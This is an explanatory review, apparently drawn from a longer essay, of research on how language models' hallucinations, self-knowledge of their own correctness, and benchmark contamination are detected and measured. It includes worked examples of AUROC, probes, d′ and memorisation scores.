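A detector based on attention to the name confuses associated hallucinations with correct answers, which is unsurprising because the labels come from blocking that attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several checks that don't rely on attention.

In one check, the researchers corrupted the hidden states at the name or at the last token. This changed the model's predictions strongly for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much less for unassociated ones. The hidden states at the name were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. The researchers also measured how well the groups separate at the last token, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.40 for correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002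 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, which means that those two groups overlapped almost completely.

These checks show that the labels capture a real difference inside the model, but the checks are less independent than they seem. Corrupting the hidden states at the name removes the same information that blocking attention does. And wrong answers selected for resembling correct ones in one respect will probably resemble them in related respects too.

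The labels could also reflect reliance on the name without any knowledge of the person. A model that has never seen a particular Japanese name can still use it to guess that the father's name is Japanese, and blocking the name would disrupt that guess. This seems to have been rare, since only 1% of answers about the least popular people were associated hallucinations.

A cleaner test would set the strength of an association without looking inside the model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models on some of them. They linked surnames to particular attributes with a strength ρ, so that the attribute is random when ρ is 0, while a ρ of 0.9 means it follows from the surname 90% of the time and is random otherwise.

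They tested detectors based on perplexity, uncertainty, attention and hidden states. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. This makes sense because when ρ is 0.9, a confident guess from the surname is usually right. The model's confidence is reasonable on average, but it doesn't help identify the one person in ten who doesn't fit the pattern.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect with real facts, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

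overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

As the overlap rose, the tested models, including GPT-5, rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. Wikipedia only approximates what these models read in training, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways. But both experiments point to the same weakness without using Cheang and colleagues' labels, so circular labelling is unlikely to explain it.

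### Knowing both candidates and choosing the wrong one

In all of these studies, a wrong answer could still mean that the model lacked the right fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test called Scientist QA to check for this. Each of its 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, except for one fact that rules one of them out. In a simple illustration, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the description mentions relativity, which is strongly associated with Einstein.

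Hu and colleagues also asked two questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. If a model answers both correctly and still picks the wrong scientist, a missing fact probably didn't cause the error. The table shows the results at the models' higher reasoning settings.

| Model | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were known | Share of all errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
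| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 chose wrongly on 37% of the questions when it had missed at least one of the separate facts, compared with 6.3% when it knew both. But about half of its errors came from questions where it knew both facts. It may have guessed some of those facts correctly on the separate questions, so the true share could be lower. Gemini's low error rate also deserves some caution, because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

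With less reasoning, the error rate rose to 24% for Claude and 37% for DeepSeek. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model made errors on more than 3.4% of questions, and most made none. The models could compare two scientists when given the facts, but had trouble retrieving the deciding fact when the question didn't ask for it directly. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can often complete a fact in its original passage but not recall it elsewhere.

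Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as was the case in 61% of the questions, so the models weren't simply picking the more familiar name. GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. A model probably knows more about a famous scientist, including the fact that rules that scientist out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, though they couldn't inspect the training data to confirm this.

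Such errors are also hard to detect from a model's hidden states or uncertainty. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, detectors based on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and those based on uncertainty had 0.53 to 0.58. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which studies the same kind of competition between associations, found that no type of detector was best on every test. Detectors that change keywords in the question worked well when a single distracting association caused the error, while those based on hidden states and uncertainty were more useful for school mathematics problems.

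### Holding on to a right answer

A model that gives the right answer may abandon it when the context changes. Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested whether familiarity affects this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 21 open models whether true statements were correct, for example that Surat is in India, then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up words, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

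The made-up statements caused the median model to stop calling 51% to 53% of the true city statements true, compared with 17% to 27% for the fictional ones. The pattern was similar for word definitions but weaker for medical facts. The unfamiliar words may not be the direct cause, because a prompt with 100 nonsense statements may also change how a model interprets the task.

Dies and colleagues varied the familiarity of the surrounding text but not of the true statements, so their results don't directly show that models hold familiar facts more firmly. The closest evidence is that, in 15 of the 21 models, the statements they abandoned often involved rare words such as "ptomaine". But ambiguous statements were also common, such as one placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio. Many people would hesitate over that statement even if they knew the name well.

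Probes on the models' hidden states changed far less. When the researchers retrained the probes with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true, fewer than 8% of the true statements lost their classification as true. Retraining a probe is a different intervention from changing a prompt, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the models may have kept much of the information that separates true statements from false ones even as their answers changed.

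### One score for every question about a name

A signal that depends only on a person's name, such as KEEN's score or the known-name features in Gemma, is the same for every question about that person. Among questions about Obama, it gives right and wrong answers the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, no matter how much training data is used or how good the probe is.

The same signal can look good when tested across many people. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right about famous people and 20% right about obscure ones, with equally many questions about each group. The signal gives all the famous people one score and all the obscure people a lower one. Then 80% of the correct answers are about famous people, and 80% of the wrong answers are about obscure people. If we pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one, the correct answer has the higher score 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of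 the time, and the two tie 32% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80, even though the signal can't rank two answers about the same person.

Such a signal is useful for deciding which people a model needs to look up, but not which claims about a person to check. In Gottesman and Geva's example, a score suggesting that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon doesn't show whether it can name the military academy he attended.

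A signal read at the end of the question can do better, because it can also reflect what the question asks. The best such signal Cheang and colleagues tested on LLaMA had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated hallucinations, so it still ranked the wrong answer above the correct one in nearly a third of pairs.

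## Whether a model can predict that it will answer correctly

A model may recognise Barack Obama's name and give his birthplace, but be unable to say who rented him his first flat in Chicago. To predict whether it will answer correctly, it has to assess the particular question, not only the name. The prediction also has to come before the answer, as a feeling of knowing does in people.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested such predictions in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model an extra output for the predicted probability of success, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and trained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was 0.67.

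The table gives the largest model's AUROC on new questions, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Filling in a missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

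Predictions learned from trivia carried over well only to arithmetic. This may not require much self-knowledge, since 7,781 − 5,071 is harder than 36 + 32 for almost any model.

The score depends on more than the subject's name. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question. The article contained the answer, but it also contained many of the question's words, so the score could have risen partly because the text looked relevant.

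### Reading the prediction from hidden states

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, which may have created the ability they measured. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a prediction that was already present in six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each trivia question, before the model wrote anything, and averaged the states separately for questions the model got right and wrong. If *m* is the midpoint between the two averages, the probe is

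*w* = (average for correct answers) − (average for wrong answers)

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (7, 9) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (6, 8), its length is 10, and *m* is (4, 5). A question with the hidden state (5, 7) scores (1 × 6 + 2 × 8)/10 = 2.2. The score is positive, so the question lies on the side of the correct answers.

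Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and tested it on other questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary that a separate OpenAI model made of the question's text. The summary contained nothing from inside the model being tested. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text alone |
|---|---|---|
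| Trivia | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the question alone was enough to predict much of what the probe predicted. The probe transferred better than the classifier to most other subjects, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general than which trivia topics are hard.

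The probe could still be detecting familiarity. Every question about a notable person asks for a birth year, so a probe can do well only by ranking the people. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, who is also well known, and the model put his birth ten years too late. Olympic questions combine a sport, an event and a year, so recognising one name helps less, and the probe did worse on them.

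On the word problems, the probe was barely better than guessing. A probe trained on those problems did reasonably well, so the hidden states contain some information about whether the model will solve them, but not along the direction that predicts success on trivia. Cencerrado and colleagues also found that questions answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. This is partly because the training counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

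Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain how a probe can succeed without detecting what a model knows. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the probe can simply learn to recognise history questions. It can also learn that questions with two options are easier, because a guess is right half the time. Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

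model's contribution ≈ (score using everything) − (score using only the question)

If the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.76, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would get approximately 0.04 from the model, since the two kinds of information can overlap. The model's contribution looks small in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), where hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points at most over features of the prompt. The paper suggests that hidden states must encode a refusal because it is the model's own decision, while correctness also depends on the world, which the model doesn't have to represent.

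### Asking the model directly

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, J is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A J above 0.5 counts as a yes. An illusion is a yes for a question the model gets wrong, and an omission is a no for a question it gets right. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B gave a yes for 68% of the new trivia questions it got wrong and a no for 12% of those it got right.

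Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where this judgement forms. They corrupted the hidden states for the subject of a question, then restored the original states one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery was strongest around two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work on other models had traced factual recall to about one-third of the way through.

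The difference suggests that the model makes the judgement after it has begun to retrieve facts about the subject. But almost any yes-or-no question might show a late peak, because the model has to turn what it has found into a "yes" or "no" at the end. Fu and colleagues don't take the result as proof of a separate mechanism for self-knowledge. Tracing an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as whether the subject's name is long, would help show how much of the late peak is specific to judging knowledge.

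### When a model learns new facts

A model that judges well whether it can answer a question should change its judgment from no to yes after it learns the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by training seven models on the answers to factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | AUROC of J, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.519, 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.529, 0.494 |
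| Qwen2.5-3B | 39%, 51% | 0.739, 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 60% | 0.724, 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66%, 72% | 0.762, 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68%, 72% | 0.819, 0.793 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74%, 76% | 0.672, 0.634 |

Every model became more accurate, but the AUROC fell in six of the seven. The two smallest models' predictions were close to chance from the start, so they had little predictive ability to lose. Only the 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly all of its ability to predict which questions it would answer correctly.

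In a separate test, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.680 to 0.874, but its AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. After training, the model predicted that it would answer almost every question correctly, whether or not it had been trained on that question. These predictions were right for about 87% of the trained questions, up from 72%. On new questions, they went from 69% right to about 55%, because training had also lowered the model's accuracy there from 0.672 to 0.546.

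The size of the loss depends on how the model is trained. On new questions, the AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519 in the main run, but only to 0.62–0.64 in three further runs with a larger batch size. When Fu and colleagues instead edited 200 facts directly into a model's weights, its AUROC on those facts fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

### Repairing the judgement

Fu and colleagues' repair begins with a less disruptive way to teach facts. The model writes its own answer, and training corrects only the wrong part. For example, if the model writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, training replaces her name with Jane Austen's and leaves the rest unchanged.

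The next stage trains the yes-or-no judgement on versions of the model saved while it was learning. The target for the same question may be "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so the model can't memorise one verdict per question. In the final stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model reasons briefly, says yes or no, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It gets 2 points for saying yes and answering correctly, and 0.5 for a valid explanation when it doesn't know. It loses 1 point for declining a question it could have answered and 2 for attempting one it couldn't answer.

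The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with each stage of the repair added to the one before.

| Training | Accuracy, trained questions | AUROC, trained questions | Accuracy, new questions | AUROC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.680 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.688 |
| Ordinary training on answers | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.546 | 0.519 |
| Correcting only the wrong part | 0.966 | 0.575 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
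| Adding judgement training | 0.967 | 0.803 | 0.699 | 0.770 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 0.961 | 0.817 | 0.692 | 0.809 |

Gentler teaching prevented the loss of accuracy on new questions but not the loss of self-knowledge. Most of the recovery came from training the judgement itself. After the full repair, the model still predicted that it would correctly answer 43% of the new questions it got wrong, and its omissions had risen from 12% to 18%. The existing method EliCal reached an AUROC of 0.810 on a model that had learned no new facts, so the repair is mainly useful for models that keep learning.

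Such models need their judgement retrained each time they learn new facts. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC of a judgement trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while retraining it each round kept the AUROC at about 0.80. The method may also depend on the starting model. In two older LLaMA-2 models, simpler training on the yes-or-no judgement left the AUROC at 0.5, which is chance level.

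### Judging before and after solving

Factual questions usually need one act of retrieval, but a maths problem can take many steps, and a model may not be able to tell in advance where it will go wrong. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve maths problems, then showed it more and more of its own reasoning and asked each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the model saw more, J moved towards 0 or 1. The AUROC also rose, but here it measures how well J predicts the model's own final yes or no, so it would rise even if the model were settling confidently on the wrong verdict.

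A later analysis of 440 problems, using the trained judgement, appears to compare J with whether the solution was correct. The AUROC was 0.60 when the model saw only the question, 0.67 with half of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. In the last case, the model was checking a finished solution rather than predicting whether it would succeed.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems in text, code and images. The first prompt forbade any calculation or partial answer. A model passed if each rating, and a fitted combination of the two, had an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of at most 0.15.

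Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to pass every test. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ratings ranked problems well, with an AUROC of 0.82 before solving and 0.74 after, but they were off by about 0.5 on average. The ratings therefore reflected which problems were harder, but not how likely the model was to succeed. Gemma 4's ratings before solving had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. With only 100 problems, small differences between models mean little.

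The models didn't consistently reason longer when they were less confident. Cao, Qin and colleagues therefore wrote a program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide when the model should try again, and accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Always making four attempts and having a model combine them reached 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost. But in a smaller test on 100 problems, the full program scored 47.0%, and retrying at random with the same number of attempts scored 45.7%, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

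The ratings also varied far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem. The standard deviation was 0.27 across problems, while the median standard deviation within a problem was 0.05. This suggests that the ratings mostly reflect how hard a problem looks and give little information about whether a particular attempt has gone wrong.

### Training models to know what they know

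A model that answers most questions correctly can appear to know itself well by always predicting that it will be right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found that Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no predictions of whether it would answer correctly were accurate on 90.7% of trivia questions. But it got 92.7% of the questions right, so predicting yes every time would have been more accurate.

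Park and colleagues therefore used a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of yes among correct answers) − z(share of yes among wrong answers)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If a model outputs "yes" for 80% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. A model that outputs "yes" equally often in both cases scores zero. Gemini scored 0.68, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

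They then trained smaller models with an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. Each copy answered a question and, in a separate prompt, said whether it knew the answer. It got one point for a correct answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew. Without the point for a correct answer, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and saying that it didn't know.

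The training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.64 to 0.94 in the 7B version. AUROC reached about 0.75 in all three Qwen models tested. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The 3B model chose correctly between answering and declining 78% of the time, up from 60%.

To rule out familiarity as the explanation, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events. This raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1% to 52% but left d′ at about 0.2. After the self-knowledge training, d′ on these questions was 0.65, even though that training used only ordinary trivia, so the skill transferred to new knowledge.

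The experiment doesn't rule out familiarity, though. Park and colleagues taught the model half of the question-and-answer pairs, and its accuracy of about 50% suggests that they tested it on both halves. If so, the questions it could answer were mostly the ones it had seen in training, and it could have predicted which ones it would answer correctly just by recognising them.

### Cues or closer access?

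Koriat argued that people judge whether they know something by what comes to mind, whether or not it is right, and Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained model. They examined 1,149 trivia questions that the model had answered wrongly all 16 times. The average J was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied and 0.81 when the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, even though it was no closer to being right.

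They also put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, leaving out any that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Related but false sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

Unrelated words made the model much less confident without making it less accurate, and false sentences made it more confident while its accuracy fell slightly. This is strong evidence that cues can affect the judgement. Fu and colleagues didn't run the same tests on the model before training, so the training may have caused some of this sensitivity.

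Besides using cues, a model may have closer access to what it knows. If so, its own hidden states should predict its success better than another model's do. In an early test, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. The predictions were therefore partly specific to each model, but the differences were small.

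Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether each of three models would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or another model's. Over all questions, probes using the model's own states did little or no better. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a signal of one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

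Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons. They had no advantage on maths. The figure for facts may exaggerate how much extra information a model's own states contain, because any signal of the other model's success is misleading on these questions. Still, there shouldn't be a gap if the probes used only the general difficulty of the question.

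Other comparisons have found no such advantage. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models judged their own and each other's answers, and were not consistently better at judging their own. Results are also mixed when models predict their behaviour instead of their correctness. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of another model's past behaviour predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record.

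Another way to control for a question's difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, but they still helped to tell the right attempt from the wrong one when both were at the same question. Familiarity with the question can't explain this, since it would be the same for both attempts. The hidden states may instead reflect how each attempt is going, which the model couldn't have known before it started.

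A model's advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions may also come from familiarity, which differs between models. If Qwen was trained on more text about a subject than Llama was, Qwen's hidden states could predict its success just by encoding how familiar the subject is.

A better experiment would separate familiarity from knowledge, as Schwartz and Metcalfe did when they strengthened either the cue or the answer. Researchers could invent people and train a model on repeated questions about some of them, without the answers. For the others, they could teach the answers in text worded differently from the questions and never show the questions themselves. Every name would appear equally often. A model that mainly uses cues should become more confident on the repeated questions even though it can't answer them, whereas a model with closer access to its knowledge should become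 more confident only about the people whose facts it has learned.

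## Familiar problems with changed conditions

A model can say where Obama was born only if it has learned the fact, but it can either remember the answer to a maths problem or work it out. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers check whether the problem was in the training data, or they change the problem and see whether the model's answer changes too. Reder and Ritter used the second approach with people. After practising an addition, people often expected to remember the answer to a multiplication with the same numbers.

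Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can be hard to spot. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's models, describes training data that contained Chinese translations of several problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Some also asked for a new quantity based on the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, so that an answer of 3/8 became 11. A search for matching phrases would miss such a problem, but a model could still learn the answer from it.

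In a milder form, called task contamination, a model has trained on many problems of the same type as the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) compares a model that has seen 3 school maths problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may use a practised routine. Whether this is a flaw is debatable, since pupils prepare for exams in much the same way.

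### Has the model seen the problem?

An unusually low loss on a problem's text is one sign that a model has seen the problem. Predictable sentences also have a low loss, so a method called Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens. A memorised sentence may lack the few surprising words that most new sentences contain.

Suppose a problem has ten tokens and the method uses the least likely 20%, or two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, their average log probability is −3.91. If it has memorised the problem and gives them 0.3 and 0.5, the average is −0.95.

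*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the method works well on exact copies but less well on paraphrases. The old and new problems also need to be comparable, because a detector can separate them by style alone if all the new ones come from a later year or a different competition. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites several studies in which similar methods did little better than chance once researchers controlled for such differences.

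Another likelihood test uses the order of the questions. No order of separate questions is more natural than another, so a model that assigns the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones has probably seen the file. For a model that hasn't seen it, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 random shuffles. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls this the most statistically careful test of its kind, but notes that it misses paraphrases and questions that entered the training data one at a time.

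Researchers can also write new questions and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. GSM1k does this with new school maths problems in the style of the older GSM8K, and *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) lists it among the ways to work around leaked tests. If the two sets are equally hard, a lower score on the new one suggests that contamination raised the old score. Equal scores don't show that the old set was uncontaminated, because a model could have seen the old problems and still be able to solve new ones.

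Newly released questions can also resemble older ones. According to Anand, researchers found that close versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, were on the internet before the contest.

### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut off the ends of test problems and asked models to continue the text. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem, which asks for how many n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

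The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. The last two sets came out after the Qwen models.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. A model can't work out an answer without knowing the question, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had learned many of the MATH-500 problems and their answers.

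A model can sometimes guess the end of a question it has never seen, especially if only a few words are missing. Anand tested seven models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. When the models saw 40% or 60% of a problem, they never reproduced the rest exactly. When they saw 80%, they did so 8.6% of the time, partly because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". The rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models.

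These results support Wu and colleagues' main finding, which was based on exact matches at 60%. Looser scoring is less reliable. When Anand also counted close matches on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand then counted a match only if models from other families typically failed to complete the same problem. This left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with matches on 11.4% of MATH-500, and every model outside its family with matches on at most 1.6%.

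The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and the resulting model completed only 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, compared with 54.6% for the original. The further training may have removed the model's ability to reproduce the wording but left the benefit of having seen the problems. Failure to complete a problem is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw it.

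### Rewarding random answers

Wu and colleagues began with a strange result from reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded answers more likely. Rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, even though random rewards should teach a model no mathematics. The same training had little effect on Llama's accuracy or lowered it.

To test whether contamination was responsible, researchers generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while training with random rewards did not reliably improve it.

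The proposed explanation depends on a limit in the training method. Each update can change a token's probability by only about 20% of its current value, so a token at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen outputs to which the model already gives a high probability, including memorised answers.

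The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit on the arithmetic but not on MATH-500. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the expected answer format. Qwen learned more than Llama from correct rewards on the new arithmetic, which suggests the more contaminated model was also better at mathematics.

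A model that has seen a problem may still work out the answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation and reasoning can coexist in a model, which makes them hard to separate by looking only at final answers.

### Changing the problem

According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that reasons should give the same answer when only a problem's wording changes and a different answer when its meaning changes, while a model that relies on memory may do the opposite.

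*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong in both Chinese and English. The Chinese is clear, but the English translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which also describes two cars driving towards each other.

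Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned the method into a score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved problems still solved after a small change)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and still solves 60 of those 80 after a small change. The share it still solves is 60/80 = 0.75, so the score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.20. This means the model solved 20 of the 100 problems only in their original form. A low score can mean either that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so readers also need the model's accuracy to interpret the score.

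Researchers have used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says "Ben is a knave", and Ben says "We are both knights". Whether or not Ann is lying, her statement means that exactly one of them is a knight. Ben's statement must then be false, so he is the knave. Changing Ben's statement to "Exactly one of us is a knight" reverses the answer, because his statement is then true and Ann is the knave.

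Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size. The models learned many of the training puzzles almost perfectly, but their memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost none right. That failure may have more to do with the usual meaning of "knight" than with memorised puzzles.

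The same training also made the models better at new puzzles, including ones with a different number of people. As training went on, Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles, but its reasoning also improved. When a puzzle it had solved was changed slightly, it became more likely to solve the changed version too.

Ordinary mistakes can also raise the score. A model that memorises nothing and solves 80% of puzzles, with its errors falling at random, would score 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Xie and colleagues therefore compared training puzzles with unseen ones and found generally higher scores on the training puzzles. The two models are now old, but the score is still useful for thinking about altered problems.

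### Three people at a round table

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. In one of the originals, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that those three are sitting in consecutive seats.

There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, ignoring order. In 10 of these, the three sit together, with one such group for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

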